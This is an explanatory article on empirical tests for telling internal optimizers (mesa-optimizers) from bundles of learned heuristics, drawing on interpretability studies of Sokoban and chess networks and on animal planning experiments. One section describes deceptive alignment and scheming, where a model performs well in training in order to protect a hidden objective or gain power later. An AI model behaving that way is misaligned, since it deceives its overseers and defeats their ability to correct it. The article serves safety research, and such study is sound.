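# Empirical tests for telling internal optimization from bundles of heuristics

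## The two pictures and what would count as evidence between them

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets. No programmer writes the resulting algorithm, and a network that reliably reaches some outcome may do so in different ways. It may be an internal optimizer, which searches over candidate outputs, plans or policies (rules that map observations to action probabilities) for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. It may instead be a heuristic bundle, a set of many simple learned rules whose combined outputs produce the behaviour without any step that compares candidates against an objective. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have proposed several tests for telling which a given network is.

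Suppose a developer trains two agents to leave mazes, and the exit always stands in the top right corner. One agent compares routes. It predicts where each open route leads and takes the shortest one to the exit. The other makes no such predictions and follows rules such as "turn towards the corner" and "leave a dead end the way you came", which training has tuned until they suffice. Both agents reach the exit every time, by much the same paths. If the developer then moves the exit to the middle of the maze, the rule-following agent will probably still head for the corner. The route-comparing agent may go to the exit, or it may take an efficient route to the corner if training left it with the objective "reach the corner". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made the general point in an interview on the podcast AXRP that a model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics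 can give the same results in training and still generalize very differently.

### The internal optimizer

The debate centres on a definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches through a space of possibilities for elements that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system".

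A system must have three things to meet the definition. The first is a search space, which for the route-comparing agent is the set of routes. The second is a represented objective, a quantity inside the system that ranks the candidates. A reward that exists only in the developer's training code does not count. The third is a selection step, in which the ranking decides which candidate becomes the output. A network that represented three routes and their lengths, but moved by a fixed rule regardless of those lengths, would lack that step.

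Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, meets the definition. It searches possible settings of the weights, scores them with an error function, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. When the resulting network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer. They give "mesa" as a Greek prefix meaning the opposite of "meta". The base objective is the function training uses to score the network, and the mesa-objective is the function the network uses in its own search. Nothing guarantees that the two agree outside the training data.

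Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is good at bringing about from what it computes. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably holds water in a bottle but runs no search itself; its designer did the searching. Some objective always fits a system's behaviour, if only the trivial one that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behavioural tests can provide only indirect evidence of this.

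Hubinger and colleagues also conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which would make it hard to judge whether a given network is one. They assumed that search leads to coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

### Why training might favour search

Some tasks create no pressure for training to produce an optimizer. For example, a model can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules. But for a long and complicated maze, a list of every correct turn is longer than a general procedure for finding paths, so a training process biased towards short descriptions might produce the general procedure even if it used only one maze.

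Hubinger and colleagues put the effect of variety into a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can build a system that performs *x* bits of search in each situation, at a one-time cost of *f(x)*, and it spreads what remains over the *N* situations as ready-made tuning. The best amount of internal search is then

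$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose, for example, that *f(x)* = *x*² and *P* = 10,000. With two situations, the best choice is a single bit of search, and tuning supplies about 5,000 bits per situation. With 200 situations, the best choice is 100 bits of search, which leaves none of the budget for tuning. More situations favor search because the same search helps in each one, while tuning has to be divided among them.

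The authors acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and they list pressures that favour heuristics instead. A penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance. Developers in 2019 also spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which for many models seemed to favour "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". Later writers have often repeated the conclusion with fewer caveats. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats compression, varied environments and tasks that need planning as converging pressures that make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that internal search can be advantageous for any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word of a text. These arguments give reasons to expect search in some networks, but they do not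 show what a particular network computes.

### The heuristic bundle

According to the heuristics hypothesis, each layer of a network contains many heuristics, and later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. A heuristic is a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a logical operation, a piece of arithmetic or the lookup of a stored fact. One heuristic might strengthen the verdict "dog" whenever earlier ones have detected a dog's ears and snout. Another might return "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Proponents think networks handle new inputs by combining existing heuristics in new ways, and that larger networks do better mainly because they have more heuristics and more ways of combining them.

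The hypothesis is compatible with planning, and its proponents allow that search may itself be built from heuristics. In a maze agent, some rules might generate routes, others might estimate their lengths, and others might suppress every route except the shortest. Each rule would be trivial, but together they would compare candidates against an objective. Under the definitions used here, that agent is an internal optimizer, because a heuristic bundle makes no such comparison. Finding simple rules inside a network therefore does little to show which picture is correct until someone works out how the rules interact.

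Critics object that the heuristics hypothesis is compatible with any result, since enough simple functions can reproduce any computation. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, for example, but a list of the gates explains almost nothing about the software. One suggestion is to limit what counts as a heuristic, for instance by requiring that it depend on fewer than five others below it or pass on no more than 30 bits of information. Such limits would make the hypothesis testable, but its proponents have preferred to leave them open until there is more experimental work. They also admit that the evidence is biased, because simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures, so reports of simple rules will accumulate whichever picture is right.

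### Partial, approximate and occasional search

A chess grandmaster with one second to move relies on habits shaped by years of slower calculation, and these often produce the move that calculation would have chosen. Some alignment researchers think that optimization inside present-day networks works in a similar way because of how those networks are built. A feed-forward network passes information once through a fixed series of layers. Tree search (following each option to its possible consequences, and those to theirs) repeats the same operation many times, and to run it the network would need a fresh copy of the operation in layer after layer. Shortcuts take less room, so these researchers expect a messy stack of heuristics that combines pieces of several search procedures, with no separate "search module" to find and no sharp point at which optimization begins.

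The argument predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit) will not rediscover the textbook algorithms for it. It also predicts that a language model will use different internal mechanisms for chess and Go, although one kind of tree search could play both. Sceptics reply that a network with enough layers for the size of the problem could well contain the textbook algorithm. They add that networks can pack many computations into the same layer, so copies of a computation take up less of the network's capacity than the argument assumes. The argument is also weaker for recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves, and for language models that write out intermediate steps, because both can apply the same operation repeatedly.

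Several kinds of system are possible between a clean optimizer and a pure bundle of heuristics. A maze agent might search partially, comparing routes at major forks and following fixed rules everywhere else. Its rules might instead approximate the choices that comparing routes would produce, without the agent comparing any routes when it runs. Such an agent is still a heuristic bundle, however good the approximation. Or the agent might search only occasionally, when its rules conflict or the maze looks unfamiliar.

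Mixtures already have some support in the related debate about whether networks represent the state of the world they act in. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point to a network trained on the board game Othello that represents the board internally and also relies on brittle heuristics. They suspect that in general-purpose systems researchers will find at most "local" world models, which operate on some inputs and not others. If search is also local, a positive test result holds for the situations tested and may not carry over to others.

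### Why the difference matters for deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the hypothesis that a model could perform well in training to protect some other objective from being trained away. Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for it: the model's objective must extend across updates to its weights, the model must represent that training selects for a particular base objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A heuristic bundle has no objective to protect in this way, although its rules can still misfire and do harm. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a closely related outcome, in which a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put the chance of this at roughly 25%, but only for models that are already coherently goal-directed and aware of their situation. Evidence about internal search bears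 on whether a model is goal-directed in this sense. How clean the search must be is a separate question, and Carlsmith treats "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness separately. Sceptics also dispute other steps of the case. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the inference that scheming is likely because more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. That objection would stand even if every capable network were an optimizer.

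### Four proposed criteria

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its persistence under perturbation, meaning that it still reaches its target after someone disturbs it on the way. Goal pursuit in novel situations counts as evidence because stored rules should fail sooner than a procedure that works out an answer for each new case. Decodable goals or values are information, readable from the network's internal states, about the outcome pursued or how much each action contributes to it. Performance that improves with thinking time suggests search because a searching system can use extra rounds of computation to compare more candidates or improve its plan before acting.

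None of these is the same as the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, and Flint accepts that the ball and valley together form a weak optimizing system, although nothing in them represents an objective. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) deliberately chose behavioural criteria, including generalization and the use of thinking time. They raised the case of a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. Such a network plans by their standard, but it might be a heuristic bundle by the standard of Hubinger and colleagues.

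Researchers who look inside networks disagree about how far the question can be answered. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a strong chess network represents future moves and depends on them in certain positions. This look-ahead uses represented future moves to choose the present one, but it need not involve comparing alternatives. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further and presents a puzzle-playing network as an actual mesa-optimizer, with an identifiable planning process and learned value function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examined both behavioural and internal methods in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and concluded that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

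### Basic tools

Many of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, its policy assigns a probability to each action, and the environment returns a reward *R*. Training adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{t' \geq t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'}$$

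Here *γ* is at most 1 and sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. A value function is an internal estimate of how good a state or action is for the objective, which in reinforcement learning usually means an estimate of this return. Designers build a value function into many agents as a training aid, so its presence does not show that the agent uses it to choose between plans.

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number called an activation. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input and carry what the network is computing. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from the activations, such as the position of the exit in a maze. Researchers usually keep probes very simple, often just a weighted sum of the activations, because a powerful probe could compute the answer itself from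 raw information that the network had left unprocessed.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. To test that, researchers use causal interventions, changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

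Two other interventions are common. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measures what the network can no longer do. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, copies selected activations from one run into the other and records how the output changes. If certain activations encode "exit on the left", patching them into an agent facing an exit on the right should make it turn left. Probes alone can mislead about which activations carry such information. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that earlier probes of the puzzle-playing network put weight both on the activations that carry the plan and on others that only correlated with it.

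## Setting up a test: definitions, rival predictions and comparison systems

Two teams that share several members studied the same neural network, which plays Sokoban, and described it differently. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, published a year later, calls it a mesa-optimizer. New evidence explains part of the change, since the later paper found a mechanism that selects between competing routes. But it also describes a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, which is looser than the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. To avoid mistaking a change in definition for a change in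 evidence, a tester has to decide before gathering data what the test is for, what each hypothesis predicts, which systems to compare and which inputs to use.

### What the test is for

Taufeeque and colleagues give three definitions, each stricter than the one before. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions. This is a very weak requirement, because any agent that keeps acting will produce one, whether or not anything inside it represents those actions in advance.

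A *causally represented plan* is one that a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can read from the network's internal state, and that changes when the tester changes that state. Write $z_t$ for the internal state at time $t$, $s_k$ for a possible state of the puzzle at a later time $k$, and $a_k$ for the agent's action there. The simple model $m$ must predict the later actions with sufficient accuracy on average:

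$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

The relation must also hold under intervention. If the tester edits $z_t$ so that $m$ reads "push this box right" instead of "push this box down", the agent should later push the box right.

*Search* is a decision process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A maze agent might use fixed rules to write a single route into memory and then follow it. This agent has a causally represented plan, but it does not search, because it never generates a second route to compare with the first.

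The definitions are ordered by how much a tester has to show, but a network can meet a later one without meeting an earlier one. For example, a network could search by comparing plans in a code too complicated for a logistic regression to read, and so fail the second definition. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in the Sokoban network but no search. Their probes did not detect a separate value for each plan, and the thinking time a level required did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They acknowledged that both checks could have missed a different kind of search.

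Look-ahead needs its own test, because an agent may store a whole route even if the later steps did not influence the first. Jenner and colleagues tested a chess network for that influence along a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the same network considers more than one sequence of moves. That is closer to search, but establishing search would also require evidence that an evaluation of those sequences determines the move.

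Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard that requires more than a represented plan that causally affects behavior, but less than search. To meet it, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The researchers accept the repair of a bad plan as evidence of evaluation. But the network might repair a plan either by comparing routes and keeping the one that scores better, or by following a rule that erases any route running into a wall.

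### What each picture predicts

In the 1970s several researchers believed that they had taught apes to use language. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, attribute the failure of that research partly to the lack of a null hypothesis, meaning a more mundane explanation that the evidence would have to rule out. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually suggested that the apes might merely have learned that a flurry of signs for food brought the food sooner. Terrace's chimpanzee, Nim, once produced a "sentence" of 16 signs that mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat".

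The mundane explanation for apparent internal search is the heuristic rival, which is the strongest search-free explanation of a test result. The table compares its predictions for the four criteria with those for an internal optimizer.

| Criterion | Internal optimizer | Strongest heuristic rival | Result that would favour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence under perturbation | Finds another route to the same outcome | Also recovers, if its rules cover the place where the disturbance leaves it | It turns away from a blocked route before reaching the block, although training never paired that block with a detour |
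| Goal pursuit in novel situations | Pursues one outcome competently, though perhaps not the intended one | Also copes, if the situation combines familiar local patterns | It chooses correctly where the familiar patterns point to the wrong action |
| Decodable goals or values | Holds several candidates and a score for each | Holds its likely next actions and an estimate of future reward | Raising the score of a rejected candidate makes the system choose it |
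| Improvement with thinking time | Improves as it compares more candidates | Improves while its rules are still passing information across the input | The gains grow with the number of candidates worth comparing |

An internal optimizer and a bundle of heuristics can both pass the plain version of every test, so the tester should look for the more specific results in the last column. Splitting a broad claim into parts also helps. For Sokoban agents, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists separate predictions about what probes can read and how a plan develops. One is that the agent refines its plan over successive rounds of computation, which would fit either kind of system. Another is that the agent can extend several partial plans in parallel. That would be evidence that it holds more than one candidate plan, although a search can also build its candidates one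 at a time.

The test also needs a strong rival hypothesis. Neuroscientists learned this from the two-step task, which they use to tell planning from habit in people and animals. The subject first chooses action A or action B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while action B does the reverse. Either state may contain a reward. Suppose a subject chooses A, lands in *b* by chance and finds a reward. A planner that knows where each action usually leads should switch to B, the more reliable way back to *b*. A simple habit learner, which records only how well each action has paid, should repeat A. Switching after such trials therefore seemed to distinguish planning from habit.

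Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, ran simulated agents through a simplified version of the task. Even the simple habit learner produced the signature at first, because of a statistical flaw that a known correction removed. Two more sophisticated learners still produced it after the correction. One learned rules such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B". The other estimated which state was currently more rewarding and made a fixed choice for each possibility. Neither worked out where its actions would lead. Both also earned more rewards than the usual habit learners, which gives a well-trained animal a reason to acquire such strategies.

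### Comparison systems

Akam and colleagues could detect these false passes because they had built the agents and knew which ones planned. To detect false passes in a test on neural networks, researchers likewise need comparison systems that they know do or do not plan.

At least one comparison system should be known to search. MuZero, a game-playing program, combines a learned network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and favours the actions with the best long-run results. A value-iteration agent is a simpler choice for a small maze. It repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours until the values stop changing, then takes the step that leads to the highest value. If such a system fails the test, the test is faulty or requires some skill other than search.

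A network that merely has a suitable structure for planning is a riskier choice, because the trained network may not use it. Guez and colleagues tested a value iteration network, whose layers imitate the algorithm just described. It solved 97% of mazes on a 32-by-32 grid but only 56% of Sokoban levels. An ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and has no structure specifically for planning, solved 92% of the Sokoban levels, so a high solve rate is poor evidence of search.

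Another comparison system should be known not to search. The safest choice is a lookup policy, which stores one action for each observation, but it cannot respond to observations missing from its table. A network trained to imitate recorded moves can respond to new inputs, but it may have learned to do more than react. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the output of an earlier system that used tree search, and it looks ahead without that search. They suggest that another strong chess network, trained to play without external search, may also have learned to look ahead or search internally. If the task is easy enough, a very shallow network or a set of handwritten rules is a better control.

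Some controls will pass. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a Sokoban network that keeps no memory between moves. A probe predicted this network's future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5% (F1 penalizes both missed and false detections), about as well as a probe did for the main network. Long-range predictions of this kind evidently do not require a system that can think for longer.

Probes need an untrained network as a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. In the machine-learning version, a probe on a language model with random weights still distinguished positive from negative film reviews with better-than-chance accuracy. Jenner and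 colleagues' chess probe predicted the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, against 15% on a randomly initialized copy, and that gap is much better evidence than the 92% alone.

A probe might compute the agent's future moves from the raw board rather than read them from the agent's activations, so Bush and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the board alone as a baseline. They also compared their interventions with random ones. Their edits to first-layer activations made the agent push a box the long way round in 56% of specially designed levels. Random edits of similar size did the same in 32%, so much of the apparent success did not depend on information about the plan.

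Probes for goals also need a positive control, a network known to contain the goal. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso described building toy models that contain a known reward and checking whether probes could find it. The planning in the first models was very easy to find, and Garriga-Alonso came to regard them as unrealistic. A probe that succeeds on such a model may still miss a reward that ordinary training has stored in a less tidy form.

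### Inputs on which shallow rules should fail

Ordinary inputs rarely distinguish internal optimization from a bundle of heuristics. Sokoban is a better test because the player cannot pull a box, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A rule such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" will often fail. Guez and colleagues made medium and hard sets of levels by repeatedly removing those that a trained agent could solve, and Jenner and colleagues similarly discarded chess puzzles that a weaker network solved. Taufeeque and colleagues objected that Bush and colleagues had tested their interventions on handmade levels, most of which did not require long-term planning. Their own best probe could redirect a box in about 49% of attempts on the hard set.

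Difficulty is an imperfect guide, since a level that defeats a small set of rules may be easy for a larger set. It is better to work out which rule the rival would use and then choose inputs that break it. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* did this by revising the two-step task so that the two actions occasionally swap their usual destinations. After a swap, the rule "after a reward in *b*, choose B" gives the wrong answer, but a planner that has noticed the swap can adjust.

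### How much one result should change the odds

A test result is evidence only to the extent that one picture made it more likely than the other did. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, sets out the calculation for a different property, but it applies here unchanged. If *O* stands for "internal optimizer" and *H* for "heuristic system", then

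$$\frac{P(O \mid \text{pass})}{P(H \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(O)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid O)}{P(\text{pass} \mid H)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose optimizers pass a test 90% of the time and heuristic systems pass it 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is an optimizer by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%. A failure would be more informative. Optimizers fail 10% of the time and heuristic systems 40%, so a failure cuts the odds to a quarter, which lowers a probability of 50% to 20%.

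A weak rival hypothesis inflates the likelihood ratio. If the tester had considered only crude rules that pass 10% of the time, the same pass would seem to multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability of internal optimization from 50% to 90%. Crude rules are usually the wrong comparison because most of them can't explain how well a network worth testing already performs. A rival that passes one test may well pass the next, so multiplying the ratios from several tests can exaggerate the evidence further.

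Testers have to measure the pass rates on systems already known to search or not to search. Koch points out that research on artificial consciousness has no systems known to be conscious or not conscious. For search, people can build both kinds of system, but few exist, most are simpler than the network in question, and their pass rates may not carry over to it. The ratio of pass rates is a rough estimate, so a tester should try several plausible values.

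Low ability can look like the absence of a goal. A maze agent might compare routes to the exit but never reach it because it cannot recognize a door. Summerfield and colleagues draw a related distinction between propensity, the tendency to attempt something, and capability, the ability to do it. Suppose that half the systems of each kind lack some skill the test requires and always fail. The pass rates drop to 45% and 30%, and a pass still multiplies the odds by 1.5. But the failure rates rise to 55% and 70%, so a failure lowers an even chance to 44% instead of 20%.

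A capable system can fail for reasons that have little to do with search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so a wrong move does not show that look-ahead was missing. A tester can reduce this problem by checking the component skills separately, and some scoring methods for language models use such checks to make a formal correction. Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only puzzles that the network solved, since they had no reason to expect the network to represent the best line of play when it had failed to find it.

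## Blocking the route and changing what the outcome is worth

Psychologists tried to distinguish planning from habit in animals long before anyone tried to do so in neural networks. They could not inspect a rat's reasons for pressing a lever, so they changed one fact about its situation and observed whether its behaviour changed accordingly. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of this research, calls an action goal-directed if the animal performs it with a representation of the goal in memory, and a habit if it does not, even if the habit also gets the animal to the goal.

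### Devaluation, free food and detours

Outcome devaluation, a test Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed in the early 1980s, changes how much an animal wants the outcome. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever. The most common method, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*, is to pair them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses less if its pressing is goal-directed, because it no longer wants the food. A habitual rat keeps pressing, because its tendency to press reflects how well pressing was rewarded in the past.

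The lever delivers no pellets during this final test. If it did, a habitual rat could learn to press less from the unpleasant pellets themselves, and would soon look goal-directed. Akam and colleagues describe a further control, in which two levers deliver different flavours and the experimenter devalues only one. General sickness would reduce pressing on both levers, so a drop only on the lever for the devalued flavour shows that the rat connects that lever with that flavour. Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of feeding on the flavour they had earned than after feeding on another flavour.

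Rats usually pass this test soon after they learn an action, but under some conditions they fail it after extensive training. The lever pressing looks the same throughout, so steady performance is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. Habits have been harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that failed to make people's behaviour more habitual through repetition. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits. Someone who still wants the outcome a little has a reason to keep responding, so a tester has to check separately that the outcome has lost its value.

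Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but makes the action unnecessary. Suppose that a press brings a pellet 5% of the time, and that no pellets arrive otherwise. The contingency between pressing and food is the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press}) = 0.05 - 0$$

The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets, so that food is as likely in a second without a press as in a second with one. Δ*P* falls to zero, although some presses still come just before a pellet. A goal-directed rat presses less because pressing no longer earns it more food. A habitual rat keeps pressing, at least for a while, because food still sometimes follows its presses. Free food may also slow pressing by drawing the rat to the food tray, so careful experimenters use two levers that earn different foods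 and give only one of the foods for free.

Detour experiments change where an action leads. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats three routes to a food box. The rats preferred the shortest route, then the middle one, then the longest. The short and middle routes shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked the short route before the shared stretch, the rats backed out and took the middle route, as they would if they were only following an order of preference. When the experimenters blocked the shared stretch, the middle route was closed too. Rats following only an order of preference should still have tried the middle route next, but most went straight to the longest one. Later repetitions gave mixed results. The design is still a good model for tests of artificial agents, because a habitual animal and a goal-directed one should choose differently at the same fork.

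Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. An agent could store a successor representation, which is a table *M* of how often each action leads, sooner or later, to each future situation. It can then value an action by combining this table with the current reward *R* of each situation:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

If the pellets become unpleasant, their *R* drops and the value of pressing drops at once. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that values computed this way are sensitive to devaluation. The agent weighs actions by what they lead to, but it looks this up in a stored table instead of working out a route. A detour test can reveal this, because the table still describes the maze as it was before the block. An agent that passes both tests is therefore more likely to be planning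 than one that passes only the devaluation test.

### Stay probabilities in the two-step task

Devaluation gives the experimenter only a few informative observations per animal. The two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, provides one on almost every trial. Action A leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, except on 30% of trials, when the destinations are swapped. In the original version, the subject then makes another choice in the state it reaches. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, the chances of reward for these choices drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

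The usual measure is the stay probability, the chance that the subject repeats its first action on the next trial. A simplified version with one possible reward in each state shows how it works. A learner with cached values stores a number *Q* for each action and moves it towards the latest reward *r*, which is 1 or 0, at a learning rate *α*:

$$Q(A) \leftarrow Q(A) + \alpha\,(r - Q(A))$$

A planner updates the value *V* of the state it reached in the same way, and then works out the value of each action from where it usually leads:

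$$Q(A) = 0.7\,V(a) + 0.3\,V(b), \qquad Q(B) = 0.3\,V(a) + 0.7\,V(b)$$

Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The subject chooses A, lands in *b* by chance and finds a reward. The habit learner raises its cached value of A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it favours A. The planner raises the value of *b* to 0.75, which makes A worth 0.575 and B worth 0.675, so it favours B. The table converts these differences into probabilities, using the amount of randomness that Akam and colleagues gave their simulated planner.

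| Previous trial | Chance of repeating the action: cached values | Chance of repeating the action: planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual destination, reward | 78% | 62% |
| Rare destination, reward | 78% | 38% |
| Usual destination, no reward | 22% | 38% |
| Rare destination, no reward | 22% | 62% |

A learner with cached values is more likely to repeat a choice that was rewarded, regardless of where the choice led. If the choice led to a rare destination, a reward makes a planner less likely to repeat it, and researchers treat this reversal as the signature of planning. Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices.

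Planning earns almost no extra reward in the original task, however. Akam and colleagues simulated both kinds of agent with their best settings, and each earned a reward on about 56% of trials. Training a network on that version would therefore barely favor planning. In their simplified version, which has more predictable destinations and larger differences in reward, the planner earned a reward on 65% of trials and the habit learner on 59%. But those changes also make a rule that imitates planning easier to learn and more rewarding.

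### A network that shows the planning pattern

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network with 48 units on the task. At each step the network received its current observation, its last action and its last reward. Training used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour from rewards without building a model of the environment, and lasted 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The researchers then froze the weights, so any further learning had to take place in the network's activations.

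The frozen network showed the planning pattern. Its stay probabilities depended on the combination of reward and destination, and the influence of earlier trials faded gradually, as it does for a planner. Wang and colleagues also examined the network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards it expected and those it received. A planning algorithm's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors. A model-free algorithm's errors accounted for almost no additional variation.

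Some AI safety researchers saw this kind of network as an early example of learned search. Sceptics replied that reinforcement learning should produce near-optimal behaviour on a simple task, whatever algorithm the network uses. The network does learn with its weights frozen, but it might do so without comparing the consequences of its actions.

Akam and colleagues had already shown how two agents can imitate planning. The simpler one follows rules such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B", and it reproduces the planning column of the table exactly if it obeys its rules 62% of the time. Only the latest trial affects this agent's choices, so researchers can detect it. Wang and colleagues found that the influence of earlier trials on their network faded gradually, which rules out this agent as an explanation of the network's behavior.

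The other imitator, the latent-state agent, makes a fixed choice based on its estimate of which state is currently better, and it is much harder to detect. In Wang and colleagues' version, the better state gave a reward 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. If the agent starts undecided and finds a reward in *b*, its belief that *a* is the better state falls from 50% to 10%, so it chooses B. The agent combines evidence from many trials, so the influence of older trials gradually fades, and it collected about as much reward as the planner. The prediction errors do little to exclude it either, because the planning algorithm that Wang and colleagues used for comparison kept the same kind of estimate.

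*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which reported an earlier version of the experiment, acknowledged that Akam and colleagues had offered other interpretations of the pattern. Later work on similar networks supports one of them. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (2022), Ji-An and Mattar fitted several kinds of model to trained networks' choices. Planning and latent-state models both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. The match improved with further training.

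Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, reached a similar result by plotting the change in an agent's preference between actions on each trial against its preference before that trial. Such plots distinguish strategies that have similar stay probabilities. For example, after one surprising reward, the preference of an agent that updates a belief barely changes if the agent was already confident, while that of a learner with cached values changes a great deal. The trained network's curves resembled those of an agent with a single belief about which state was better, and differed from those of planners. Although the curves deviated slightly from the belief-updating model, belief updating without planning is still the best current explanation of the planning-like pattern in these networks.

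The result also affects how to read work on language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave the two-step task to GPT-3, an early large language model, as a series of written prompts and concluded that it used a deliberate, model-based approach. The objection has less force here than it does for the network of Wang and colleagues, because GPT-3 had no long training on the task during which it could learn a special rule. But GPT-3 would have behaved in much the same way if it had simply linked a reward in a particular place with the action named alongside it.

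### Closing the loophole

Both imitators succeed only while A remains the better way to reach *a*. They fail when the usual destinations are occasionally swapped, as in the mouse experiments of *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. But a network trained with swaps throughout could learn a more complicated rule. It would have only four situations to distinguish, since either *a* or *b* is the better state and the destinations are either normal or swapped. The network could estimate which situation holds and store one response for each.

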